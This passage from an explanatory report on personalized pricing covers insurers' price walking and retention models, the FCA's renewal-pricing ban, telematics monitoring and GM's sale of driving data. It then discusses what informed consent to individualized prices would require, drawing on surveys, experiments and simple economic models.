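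Uber's notice is weak evidence that it personalizes fares. The law firm Proskauer notes that the law's definitions are potentially broad, but that it exempts ride companies that use location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration. Uber may have posted the notice because it uses other data to set fares, or because its lawyers wanted to be safe. The notice doesn't have to say which data the company used or whether the data raised the price. A missing notice doesn't show that a company isn't using personal data, since it may be breaking the law or reading it narrowly. Groundwork Collaborative thinks the notices may be more useful to investigators than to shoppers, because they show which companies to examine first.

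## Evidence from insurance: pricing risk and pricing loyalty

A bottle of ketchup costs a shop the same whoever buys it, but a year of car insurance costs an insurer more for some drivers than for others. Ignoring other costs, suppose an insurer charges every driver 500 a year, when half have expected claims of 300 and half have expected claims of 700. A rival that can tell the two groups apart offers the safer drivers 350, and they leave. The insurer now collects 500 from each remaining driver but expects to pay 700 in claims, so it has to raise its price or close. Few people ask insurers to charge everyone the same price, and the dispute is about insurers that charge for something other than risk.

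The evidence is also better than in retail because regulators can order insurers to hand over their records, while outsiders studying retail had to work backwards from screenshots.

### What a premium consists of

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used its power as the insurers' regulator to study home and motor insurance. Its interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), splits a premium before tax into the claims the insurer expects from the customer, the cost of finding and serving the customer, and a margin. An insurer that based its prices only on cost would add the same margin for everyone, but only one firm in the FCA's sample did so.

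Price optimization means setting the margin according to how likely the customer is to leave. Insurers estimate this with a retention model, which predicts the chance that a customer will renew at each possible price. For example, two drivers might each cost the insurer 500 a year, 400 in expected claims and 100 in expenses, but one compares quotes every year and the other never does. The renewal chances here are invented, and average profit is the chance of renewal times the margin.

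| Renewal price | Margin | Chance that the driver who compares renews | Average profit | Chance that the driver who doesn't renews | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 50 | 80% | 40.00 | 95% | 47.50 |
| 600 | 100 | 35% | 35.00 | 92% | 92.00 |
| 650 | 150 | 15% | 22.50 | 88% | 132.00 |
| 700 | 200 | 5% | 10.00 | 80% | 160.00 |
| 750 | 250 | 2% | 5.00 | 60% | 150.00 |

The insurer does best by charging the first driver 550 and the second 700, although they are equally likely to crash.

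An insurer that expects customers to stay can afford to lose money on them at first. Suppose a policy costs the insurer 500 a year to provide, and it charges new customers 450. If 80 percent of them renew at 550, and 80 percent of those renew again at 600, the insurer loses 50 per original customer in the first year, then earns an average of 40 in the second and 64 in the third. The FCA calls these yearly increases "price walking" and found that most firms in its sample did it.

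The firms' pricing models used from fewer than 50 to more than 400 facts about a customer. Some, such as the customer's browser and the time of day they bought, have no obvious connection to crashes or burglaries. But firms used others, such as the customer's age or whether the house had a smoke detector, both to estimate risk and to set the margin. A regulator therefore can't tell from a list of variables whether an insurer is pricing risk, and has to find out how the insurer uses them.

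### Who overpaid in Britain

The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. According to the summary of final findings from the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, many of them mistakenly believed that their insurer was offering a competitive renewal price.

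In the FCA's consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as having little money to fall back on. Among people with combined buildings and contents insurance, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with larger incomes. This counts against CCIA's argument that poorer customers tend to get the discounts, at least in this market, where the discounts went to people who switched. Switching takes time and some understanding of insurance, and the FCA found that people who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance.

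Some of what these customers overpaid went to lower prices for new customers, who sometimes paid less than their policies cost to provide. Insurers also spent an estimated £2.3 billion a year on attracting business, partly because customers had to keep switching to get a good price.

### What the British ban changed

Since January 1, 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy in Britain may not quote more than it would charge an equivalent new customer. The FCA expected the rule to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance. It also warned that people who switched regularly could end up worse off.

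*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), written for the FCA, examined millions of policies from before and after the ban. Its average prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Policy | New customers, 2019–21 | New customers, 2022 to early 2024 | Existing customers, 2019–21 | Existing customers, 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
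| Home | £176.64 | £222.36 | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £569.38 | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers roughly halved, from £95.38 to £49.17. Nearly all of the change came from new customers paying more, since the average price for existing customers fell by only 49 pence. But existing customers avoided an increase while the claims insurers expected on home policies rose by almost half.

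New motor customers paid £20.76 more than existing customers before the ban and £109.19 more after it. New customers are riskier on average, so they should pay more. The gap was smaller before the ban because existing customers were overpaying relative to their risk.

Repair costs rose sharply over the same years, so these averages can't show how the ban affected prices. Chan and colleagues therefore compared policies on which insurers had raised prices steeply at renewal with policies on which they hadn't. The ban should have affected the first group more. They estimated that it cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a plausible range from 68 pence to £12.59. Over ten years, the reduction comes to about £1.6 billion. They found no statistically significant effect in home insurance.

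A saving of £6.63 is just over 1 percent of the average motor premium. The relative prices of new and existing customers moved by £88 in motor insurance and £46 in home insurance, so the ban seems to have redistributed far more than it saved. New customers paid more, including people who used to switch every year for a cheap first policy. Chan and colleagues had records of policies but not of people's circumstances, so they couldn't tell whether the losers were mostly savvy shoppers or poorer people who had depended on the low prices, or whether the winners were mostly vulnerable people or wealthy ones who had never bothered to switch.

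Existing home customers still pay more on average, and insurers can often justify this under the rule. People who care little about price when they first buy are more likely to stay, and an insurer may charge them a higher margin from the start. In the earlier example, the driver who never compares quotes could still pay 700 if the insurer would also charge 700 to a new customer with the same profile. The rule limits the penalty for staying, but it doesn't stop insurers from estimating willingness to pay. Competition for new customers restrains them, since even people who never shop around at renewal may look at a few quotes when they first buy.

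Insurers might also get around the rule. Chan and colleagues describe "brand cycling", in which a firm sells one brand cheaply until it has enough customers, then raises that brand's price for everybody and attracts new customers with another brand. A firm could also launch a cheaper "bronze" version of a policy and leave its existing customers on "silver". The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one price-comparison site almost tripled after the ban. Fairer Finance, a consumer research firm, thought it strange that the FCA distanced itself from the idea that the ban had sped up the move to basic cover. Chan and colleagues found no drop in the features that policies included, but they may have missed one because a quarter of the firms in their sample sold no essentials policies. The rising cost of living could also have increased demand for cheaper cover.

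### Allstate's retention model

Nearly every US state requires car insurers to base premiums on expected claims and a limited overhead, according to an investigation by The Markup (2020), a nonprofit newsroom. An insurer that follows this rule can't charge customers more for being unlikely to leave, a practice known as price optimization. At least 18 states and Washington, D.C. had publicly prohibited the practice by then. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) counted 15 states that explicitly outlawed it.

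Enforcing these rules is difficult. New Mexico regulators approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it, which is their normal practice, and did not know whether it used a retention model. Louisiana's chief insurance actuary told The Markup that regulators often didn't know what went into insurers' models.

The most detailed evidence comes from Maryland. In 2013 Allstate told the state's regulators that, according to a new risk model, nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying the wrong premium. It proposed to move each of them partway to the premium the model indicated, using a retention model with dozens of variables about how much customers would pay and whether they would cancel after a sharp increase, according to Consumer Reports' *CR State Insurance Commissioner Letter* (2020). When the regulators asked for more information, Allstate gave them figures for every customer,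 which The Markup and Consumer Reports later analyzed.

People who paid about $1,900 or more every six months and were due an increase faced increases of up to 20 percent. People with cheaper policies faced increases of no more than 5 percent. Nobody's premium would fall by more than half a percent.

| Customer | Premium for six months | Change called for by the risk model | Change Allstate proposed |
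|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 |
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 |
| Man, 36, Prince George's County | over $7,500 | −$3,772 | −$26 |
| Woman, 45, Millersville | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |

The two 42-year-olds needed almost the same increase, but Allstate proposed to raise one's premium by eight times as much as the other's. By Allstate's own figures, both would still have paid less than their risk called for, the one with the larger increase by $459 and the other by $1,081. The remaining two customers would have overpaid because of the half-percent limit on discounts, which applied to everybody and required no prediction about any individual. Across Maryland, the withheld discounts would have totaled more than $10.5 million in the first six months, and people over 62 were overrepresented among those who would have missed out.

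Allstate said it wanted to minimize disruption for customers and the reporting was misleading because the plan never took effect. Avoiding a shock is a good reason to phase in an increase, but not to hold back a discount. The best defence of limiting discounts is that it helps cover the cost of keeping other customers' increases small.

Maryland's regulators rejected Allstate's plan in 2014 because it treated people with similar risks differently. Georgia rejected another Allstate proposal in 2019, although the company argued that every variable in the algorithm complied with state law. Like a list of rating factors, that argument doesn't establish how the variables are used, since an insurer can use a legal variable such as age to set its margin. Allstate's filings in at least ten other states mentioned a retention model, but The Markup couldn't tell whether it worked like the one in Maryland.

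The Markup reported in *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) that experts in a California case accused Allstate of overcharging the customers it considered most loyal by around $1 billion over a decade.

### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

A retention model helps an insurer predict which customers will accept a higher price. Driving data help the insurer estimate a customer's risk, so safe drivers may want to share them. Jin and Vasserman used records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016 to study a large American insurer that let customers choose whether to share their driving data.

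The insurer offered monitoring to new customers just before they saw their prices. Those who accepted plugged a small device into the car for up to six months. The insurer told them the device would record mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, but not exactly how these would affect the price. They got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6 percent, and a later discount or surcharge based on their driving. In the first two months, the insurer told them what their discount was likely to be, and they could drop out without a penalty. About 27 percent of those who started did not finish, and nearly all of them left during those two months.

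On average, 10 to 20 percent of customers completed the monitoring program. While monitored, they had about 30 percent fewer claims than they would have had otherwise. They were also safer drivers to begin with, and in the six months after the device was removed, they still had 22 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. Their renewal discount averaged 7 percent. The insurer didn't raise prices for those who refused, though it might have in a less competitive market.

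Jin and Vasserman then estimated what monitoring was worth to each side. The average driver would have needed to gain $93 to accept it, because of the loss of privacy, the effort of driving more carefully, or the bother of deciding. After subtracting this cost for those who joined, all customers, including those who refused, gained an average of $11.60 a year. The insurer gained $7.90 and its rivals lost $6.20, so the total gain was $13.30. Nearly two-thirds of it came from safer driving. These figures are simulated, and the model assumed that rivals would not change their prices.

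The insurer kept the driving scores to itself, which gave it an advantage much like the one it has over loyal customers. Suppose a safe driver costs 300 to insure, but rivals can't see the score and charge 400. The insurer can charge 370, which saves the driver 30 and leaves the insurer 70. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that the insurer could charge safe drivers less than its competitors while earning a higher markup. Requiring the insurer to share the scores would lower monitored drivers' premiums. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers would lose overall, because the insurer would have less reason to pay people to join.

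### Drivers whose data General Motors sold

Monitoring no longer requires a plug-in device. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* explains that insurers can get driving data from a phone app or, for some drivers, from the car itself. In General Motors cars, the data came through OnStar, a service that gives directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash.

According to the FTC's complaint, GM could collect large amounts of driving data only after drivers enrolled in OnStar and then in a feature called Smart Driver. GM gave away the basic OnStar plan, often for several years. CyberInsider's *FTC Bashes General Motors (GM) for Selling Driver Tracking Data* reported that the FTC criticized GM for combining the Smart Driver opt-in with unrelated notifications about vehicle maintenance. One customer complained about the sign-up process: "They said nothing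 about reporting it to a third party."

GM sold drivers' data to Verisk and LexisNexis, brokers that supply insurers. Volvoikar (2026) wrote on the technology site Techlicious that GM recorded drivers' locations and behavior, including hard braking and late-night trips, as often as every three seconds. He described a driver whose premium rose by 80 percent after GM shared her records. This one case can't show how much of the increase was due to the data, or whether she was a riskier driver than her insurer had assumed.

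If she was, her new premium may have been accurate risk-based pricing. But the secrecy still did harm. Drivers who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to drive more carefully, so this arrangement lost the safer driving that made up most of the gain in Jin and Vasserman's study. Drivers also had less chance to escape a bad score by changing insurers, since the brokers could sell it to any of them. And GM paid drivers nothing for their data. The company reportedly earned about $20 million from selling data on millions of vehicles, or at most about $10 a vehicle. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study wanted $93 to accept monitoring. That figure reflects more than privacy concerns, but the gap suggests that GM could not have afforded to buy most drivers' consent.

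The FTC brought its case in January 2025, alleging that GM had used a misleading enrollment process and sold the data without drivers' consent. The final order, of January 14, 2026, bars GM from sharing location and driving data with consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires "affirmative express consent" before it collects, uses or shares data from its cars, with some exceptions, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*. Some commenters worried about insurance that depends on driving data. The FTC replied that GM owners could still send their data straight to their insurer to get a discount.

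California announced a settlement with GM in May 2026 that includes a $12.75 million penalty. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM sold the names, locations and driving records of hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024, while its privacy policy said it did not sell such data. GM replied that the settlement concerned a product it had dropped in 2024 and reinforced privacy steps it had already taken, Quartz (2026) reported.

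GM's sales of driving data hadn't raised Californians' premiums, probably because state law forbids insurers to use such data in setting rates. California still penalized the company, which had collected the data to run OnStar, for keeping them longer than the service required and selling them for a purpose its customers had never agreed to.

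## Whether a shopper's consent can be informed and free

General Motors' customers had all clicked to turn on the service that recorded their driving, yet the FTC and California both accused the company of selling the records without their consent. Sellers who individualize prices rely on the same kind of click. Whether that click gives them permission depends on what shoppers must know and be able to do for their consent to count.

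### What valid consent requires

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) take their standard for informed consent from medical research in their University of Pennsylvania report, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. Robert J. Levine, who wrote on the ethics of such research, defined informed consent as the voluntary agreement of someone who understands enough to decide and is under no coercion or "undue inducement".

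To meet this standard, a shop would have to tell the shopper what it does with the data, and the shopper would have to understand it. A forty-page privacy policy can contain every fact without anyone taking them in. The shopper would also need a realistic choice to refuse, and the agreement would have to cover one specific use of the data and be possible to withdraw. US regulators already apply something like the requirement that consent be specific. In August 2026, the FTC warned against basing prices on data that people had not agreed to hand over "for that purpose". According to Proskauer, California's attorney general stressed a similar rule in the state's privacy law in January 2026, when he announced a sweep of businesses suspected of surveillance pricing.

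The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study nearly met all these conditions. Drivers could refuse monitoring or drop out early at no cost, but they didn't know exactly how their driving would change the price.

A shop that individualizes prices silently meets none of the conditions for informed and free consent, because nobody can refuse a practice they haven't heard of. It may still have consent under American law. Turow and colleagues explain that US rules mostly accept implicit consent, so a company that describes its practices in a privacy policy can use the data of anyone who doesn't opt out. The European Union requires explicit consent.

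### Four things a shopper might agree to

Even explicit consent can cover less than the seller assumes. Suppose a parent joins a supermarket's loyalty scheme in January and ticks a box that lets the shop record purchases. In March the parent starts ordering infant formula with the fastest delivery. The shop's software classifies the parent as rushed and less concerned about price, as in the FTC staff's hypothetical case. In April the shop doesn't send the parent a coupon, and the parent pays 30 dollars for a tin that other members get for 26.

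| What the parent might agree to | What the shop did | What the parent did |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of data | Recorded each purchase | Ticked a box in January |
| Inference from the data | Concluded that the parent was rushed | Knew nothing of it |
| Use of the inference to set a price | Withheld the coupon | Knew nothing of it |
| The price | Charged 30 dollars | Paid it in April |

Paying 30 dollars shows that the formula was worth at least that much to the parent at that moment. It doesn't show that the parent accepted how the shop set the price, just as accepting a salary doesn't mean agreeing to let the employer read your letters to find out how little you would take. The parent may have paid only because they were mistaken about how the price was set. If another shop sells the tin for 26 dollars and the trip takes 2 dollars' worth of the parent's time, going there saves 2 dollars.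 But a parent who thinks everybody pays 30 has much less reason to look for another shop than one who knows that other members pay 26.

Consent to data collection doesn't imply consent to what the shop infers from the data, how it uses the inference, or the price it then offers. People give a shop their address for delivery, which doesn't by itself permit the shop to estimate their income from it. A shopper could agree to the collection, the inference and its use by asking for personal offers, and then turn down every offer as too expensive.

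### Agreeing to a conclusion nobody has drawn yet

The shop inferred from formula orders that a parent was rushed. It could not have described this inference when the parent ticked the consent box in January, because the parent had not yet ordered any formula.

A shopper can consent to an inference without knowing its result, just as a patient can agree to a cholesterol test without knowing what it will show. But the patient knows what the doctor is trying to find out, and that agreement doesn't permit the laboratory to run a pregnancy test on the same blood. Similarly, a shopper can agree in advance to let a supermarket estimate, from purchases there, how much they would pay for groceries. Agreeing that the shop may use data "to improve our services" isn't consent to any particular inference, because it doesn't specify what the shop may try to find out.

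People who know the question still can't judge how much their data give away, as with the Wikipedia visits in Shiller's estimates. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) tested this in an experiment in which participants answered a survey about themselves, knowing that a statistical model would use their behavior to set the price of a product. When the survey was obviously related to the product, participants were better at adjusting their answers to get a lower price. When the connection was remote, and the inference therefore harder to foresee, they asked for less privacy and made worse choices about it.

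A shop could deal with this by asking again once it has made the inference: "We think you have a new baby. May we use that to choose your offers?" Many people would find the message alarming. A shop that doesn't send it for that reason can reasonably guess that the shopper would have said no in January. Even a firm no might not be enough, since the shop may reach the same conclusion from other people's data.

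### What people understand when they click

Turow and colleagues asked 2,014 American adults in August and September 2022 whether 17 statements about the internet and the law were true or false. About 77 percent got nine or fewer right, which the researchers graded as a fail, and one person earned an A. Guessing by coin toss would produce a fail about 69 percent of the time. The public did worse than that mainly because people could answer "don't know" and often did.

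Some of the statements have little to do with shopping, such as one about whether large cities have banned the police from using facial recognition, but respondents also did poorly on the more relevant ones. Only 38 percent knew that an online store may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are. Another 25 percent believed that this was illegal, which gives them less reason to check for it. Only 44 percent knew that a site with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission.

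*How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 adults. In it, 67 percent said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, up from 59 percent in an earlier survey. About 56 percent frequently click "agree" without reading the policy, and 69 percent see privacy policies as something to get past. Yet 78 percent trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their personal information. Turow and colleagues found a similar figure, 69 percent, and suggest that people mean they trust themselves more than they trust marketers.

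Awareness of individualized pricing itself appears to be lower still. In three focus groups that Lake Research Partners ran for the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), some people recognized dynamic pricing in airfares and ride-hailing, but almost nobody knew of prices based on personal data. Many suspected that their phones were listening to them. In the quiz, 44 percent likewise wrongly believed that some social media platforms use people's phones to listen in on conversations. People who worry about their phone's microphone may overlook the data collected through their loyalty card.

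These surveys measure what people know before anyone explains anything to them. A patient who knows little biology can still consent to an operation if the surgeon explains it well. Ignorance is a serious problem for consent by privacy policy, because readers have to fill in whatever the policy leaves vague. Researchers have to give people a clear explanation to find out whether it would solve the problem.

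### Whether a notice changes anything

In 2019 and 2020, the OECD had researchers test notices of personalized pricing on 210 adults in Dublin and 210 in Santiago, Chile (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021, *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*). Participants first did a task that revealed something about what they might pay. They then shopped, sometimes with real purchases, from two retailers on separate browser tabs. One retailer raised or lowered some of its prices for each person. A third of the participants saw repeated notices that this retailer had used their personal data to calculate its prices. Another third saw the same notices with a warning that the prices might be higher or lower than other people's. The rest saw no notice.

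Between 6 and 38 percent of participants in Dublin and between 4 and 15 percent in Santiago remembered a notice, depending on its wording and on what counted as remembering. The notices did not change what people bought, although the other retailer's price was one click away. On items with raised prices, people paid an average of 2 percent more than they would have on the other tab. Some may have had no reason to care about so small a difference, and with about 70 people per version in each city, the test could have missed a modest effect on awareness. Still, when asked, two-thirds of participants in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought sellers should not be allowed to individualize prices online.

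In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) addressed the problem of unread notices by putting the notice on a screen that participants had to pass through. The 1,207 participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after a purchase, and fell by $1 after a refusal. Everyone knew that an algorithm set the prices. Some participants also read that their own decisions might change the price in later rounds. The typical reader spent 24 seconds on the notice, and 96 percent then answered a question about it correctly.

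In the first round the notice made no difference. In the second round, 25 percent of people who had read it bought the card, compared with 45 percent of those who had no notice and knew it was their last round. Porat reports this gap of 20.5 percentage points as evidence that disclosure makes people hold out for a lower price, but people in their last round had no reason to hold out. A better comparison is with people who had no notice and still expected more rounds, of whom 27 to 31 percent bought. Compared with them, the notice lowered purchases by about four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have learned to hold out mostly by watching the price move. Shoppers facing real individualized prices rarely get to learn this way, since they see one price and can't tell what would have changed it.

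Porat also tested a form of withdrawal by letting some participants delete the record of their decision after each round. Deleting it froze the price. Participants tended to delete the record after buying and keep it after refusing, as someone who understood the system would. A shopper who deletes a year of purchases from a loyalty account is much less able to predict the effect on next week's prices.

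In five studies with 1,675 people, *That is (Data) Exploitation!* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2025) found that people were less willing to buy when a notice explained which personal data AI had used to set the price than when it said only that AI had set the price, because the explanation made them feel that the seller was exploiting their data. A seller that must publish a notice therefore has a reason to keep it vague. New York's law doesn't prevent this, because the sentence it requires doesn't name the data used: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (quoted in Nguyen, 2025, *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law*).

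Sellers can also lose customers by being vague, though. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 people used a simulated shop that offered a helpful AI personalization service in return for personal data, which might leak to another company's pricing algorithm. When people didn't know how likely a leak was, they were substantially less willing to use the service than when they faced an equally large loss unrelated to their data. They turned down a service that would have benefited them on average.

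Turow and colleagues conclude that informed consent at scale is a myth. Consumer Reports (2026) calls it a "legal fiction" and wants businesses, not shoppers, to carry the burden of protecting privacy. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because nearly everyone can understand one short notice if they have to stop and read it. But at 24 seconds each, ten such notices a day would take about 24 hours a year, and 73 percent of people in the Pennsylvania survey already said they had no time to keep up with ways to control what companies know about them. So consent could work for a few important decisions, such as whether a shopper's regular supermarket may individualize prices, but not for every site a person visits.

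### When a discount buys agreement

Defenders of individualized pricing say shoppers already consent to it knowingly when they join a loyalty scheme. The Wise Marketer's *Loyalty Marketing is Making Headlines for the Wrong Reason* describes loyalty marketing as "permission-based". Supporters quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Surveillance Pricing Update* add that people should be free to decide whether a program's benefits make it worth joining. Discounts do attract people. Most of the 2,011 American shoppers surveyed for the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (2025) said they would change retailers for 20 percent off.

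Turow and colleagues argue that people hand over data because they feel they have no choice. When asked about a hypothetical supermarket offering discounts for personal information, 47 percent of people accepted the offer. Of those who accepted, 81 percent were "resigned", meaning they wanted control over what marketers learn about them but believed they had little. Only about half of them agreed in principle with trading data for benefits.

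Resignation can explain only a small part of why some people hand over their data, because it is almost as common among people who don't. Of the people who accepted, 81 percent were resigned, but so were 74 percent of the whole sample, which implies about 68 percent of those who didn't accept. The label also covers nearly everyone who feels they have little control, since 91 percent want control.

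The survey's best-known result, that 88 percent reject data collection as a fair exchange for a discount, also needs careful reading, because the statement they rejected described companies collecting information "without my knowing it". More than 90 percent had rejected the same idea in an earlier survey of 1,500 people, reported by Fortune (2015). This is strong evidence that people object to secret collection but weak evidence of how they view an open trade. In the same survey as the 88 percent result, 39 percent agreed that it was acceptable for a store to use its information to improve its service. Between two-fifths and half of Americans seem willing to make some open trades. In a December 2025 poll of 2,000 people by Talker Research, 48 percent said they would be more likely to shop where they could opt out of data-based pricing, even if it meant losing discounts, and 42 percent said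 it would make no difference.

Disapproving of a pricing practice in a poll doesn't mean a shopper will refuse to buy. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports a second Dutch survey, of 1,202 people, in which some pricing practices that companies had used for decades were almost as unpopular as online price discrimination. People keep buying from companies that use those practices.

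The defenders are right that many shoppers will trade data for savings. Whether a particular trade is fair depends on what the shopper would have paid without the scheme. Suppose two shops each sell a weekly basket for 100 dollars and then launch loyalty schemes that record purchases.

| | Shelf price after launch | Member price | Advertised saving | Member's gain compared with before | Cost of refusing compared with before |
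|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shop B | 108 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Shop A pays members for their data and charges non-members nothing extra. Shop B pays members nothing and charges people for withholding their data, yet it advertises the larger saving. In a survey or a sales record, joining either scheme would look like the same voluntary trade.

Refusing Shop B's scheme costs 416 dollars a year, about 1.4 percent of an income of 30,000 dollars and 0.3 percent of an income of 150,000. The digital rights group EFF opposes charging people more for keeping their data private, partly because the pressure is greatest on people with low incomes and could divide society into privacy "haves" and "have nots". This objection applies fully to Shop B but is weaker against Shop A, since a good offer isn't coercive just because turning it down means missing out. Levine's warning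 about undue inducement still applies to Shop A if someone needs the 5 dollars badly enough to agree to anything. A shopper who can walk to another store that charges 100 dollars without a scheme is much freer to refuse Shop B than one who can't.

Even in Shop A's scheme, a member has agreed only to exchange purchase records for a price that every member gets. If the shop later uses those records to give members different discounts, it needs a new agreement, for the same reasons that ticking the box in January didn't cover the withheld coupon. The Wise Marketer points out that a bill by Senator Gallego would exempt genuine discounts for anyone who "affirmatively and knowingly enrolls" in a loyalty program. Under a strict reading of "knowingly", members would have to know how the shop decides each member's discount.

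### The least a request would have to say

A supermarket that wanted valid consent to individualize prices could put one screen in front of its members, separate from the terms for joining the scheme:

> **May we set your prices using your shopping record?**
>
> If you say yes, we will use what you bought from us in the past 12 months to estimate how much you would pay for groceries. Your price may then be higher or lower than the shelf price. We will always show you both.
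>
> We will not use data from anyone else, and we will not try to work out your health, income or family situation.
>
> If you say no, you will pay the shelf price and keep the same member discounts as everyone else. You can change your answer in the app at any time, and we will then delete our estimate.
>
> Yes / No

The request takes less than a minute to read. It states the data, the inference and the use, and lets the shopper accept or reject each price at the till. The limit on other inferences requires the supermarket to ask again before acting on a guess about a new baby. The promise about member discounts means that shoppers aren't penalized for refusing. Shoppers who agree need to see the shelf price beside each offer to judge whether to change their answer.

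With both prices on display, hardly anyone would knowingly pay more than the shelf price. Members whose individualized prices were higher would withdraw consent, leaving the supermarket to give discounts to the rest. It could recover the money by raising the shelf price for everyone, as Shop B did, and refusing consent would not protect a shopper from that increase.

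## How other people's data sets the price of those who refuse

Members who refused the supermarket's request would pay the shelf price, but the shop's best shelf price depends on who still pays it. When other members agree to individualized prices, the shop may have a reason to charge the rest more, even if it never looks at their records.

In the film download example, a seller with no data offers all five buyers a price of 6. Suppose the three who value the film least share data proving that they would pay at most 6, without showing exactly how much. This splits the buyers into the earlier groups, {10, 8} and {6, 4, 3}. The seller charges the sharers 3 and raises the refusers' price to 8, because it now knows that the refusers value the film at 10 and 8.

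| Valuation | Shares data? | Price before | Price after | Surplus before | Surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | No | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 (doesn't buy) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 (doesn't buy) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers' total surplus stays at 6, but 4 of it moves from the refusers to the sharers. The seller's revenue rises from 18 to 25.

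The refusers pay more because the buyer willing to pay up to 6 has left their group. While that buyer was charged the same price as the refusers, the seller would have lost a sale by charging more than 6. If only the buyers willing to pay up to 4 and 3 had shared their data, the seller would have kept charging the others 6.

Here the seller learned about the refusers from the refusal itself, which works only if people who refuse tend to be willing to pay more. A seller can also train a model on the people who share their data and apply it to the few facts the seller still has about everyone else. Someone who refuses to share a purchase history still has to give a delivery address. If sharers on the same street rarely switch shops when prices rise, the model will predict the same for the refuser, whatever their reason for refusing.

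### Whether silence gives everything away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how voluntary disclosure can lead everybody to disclose, a result known as unraveling. Suppose five drivers have expected claims of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, and an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each the average, 500. The drivers with expected claims of 300 and 400 prove their records to get a lower price. The other three average 600, so the insurer charges them that, and the 500 driver now has a reason to disclose too. The remaining two average 650, so the 600 driver also discloses. The insurer then concludes that anyone still silent has expected claims of 700.

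Not all real drivers behave this way. Most customers in Jin and Vasserman's study declined monitoring, and the insurer didn't charge them more for it.

Unraveling is weaker still when a seller prices by willingness to pay, because a buyer who proves exactly what they would pay can expect to be charged that amount. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023) modelled a single seller whose product costs nothing to supply. In their main example, rescaled to dollars, buyers' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100. With no data, the seller charges $50 and earns an average of $25 per buyer, and buyers get an average surplus of $12.50.

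Suppose first that each buyer can reveal everything or nothing, much like choosing whether to allow tracking. Then no buyer does better than under the uniform price, because everyone who values the product above the price for silent buyers stays silent, and the seller's best price for a group that includes all of those people is never below 50. Buyers can do much worse. If the seller assumes that a silent buyer values the product at 100, it charges silent buyers 100, so buyers lose nothing by revealing everything, and they all end up with no surplus. But it's equally stable for everyone to stay silent and face a price of 50.

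A small burden on either choice can decide between the two outcomes. If revealing data is even slightly burdensome, everyone stays silent and the seller charges 50. If staying silent is the burdensome choice, say because it takes a dollar's worth of clicking through menus, a buyer who values the product at 50.50 would rather reveal than stay silent and pay 50. Once the buyers with values between 50 and 51 have left the silent group, the seller raises its price to 51, and the next few leave too. This continues until nobody is silent. In this model, buyers are no better off with a tedious opt-out than with none.

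Buyers can gain if they can prove a range for their value without revealing the exact figure. Suppose everyone who values the product below 50 has a card that proves it, as a student card roughly does. The seller charges cardholders 25 and everyone else 50, so people between 25 and 50 gain and nobody loses. With further cards for people below 25, below 12.50 and so on, buyers' average surplus rises to 16.67 and the seller's earnings to 33.33. Buyers don't gain by proving their exact value, because someone who values the product at 51 and proved it would pay 51 instead of 50.

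Whether refusers pay more depends on the maximum valuation the card proves. For the film, a card proving a valuation of at most 4 cuts the price for two people and leaves the other three paying 6. A card proving a valuation of at most 6 raises the refusers' price to 8. Buyers as a whole do slightly better with the first card, and the seller with the second. In an earlier version of their paper, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) suggested that an intermediary could verify such ranges for buyers. They added that buyers would need some coordination, since everyone might still reveal everything.

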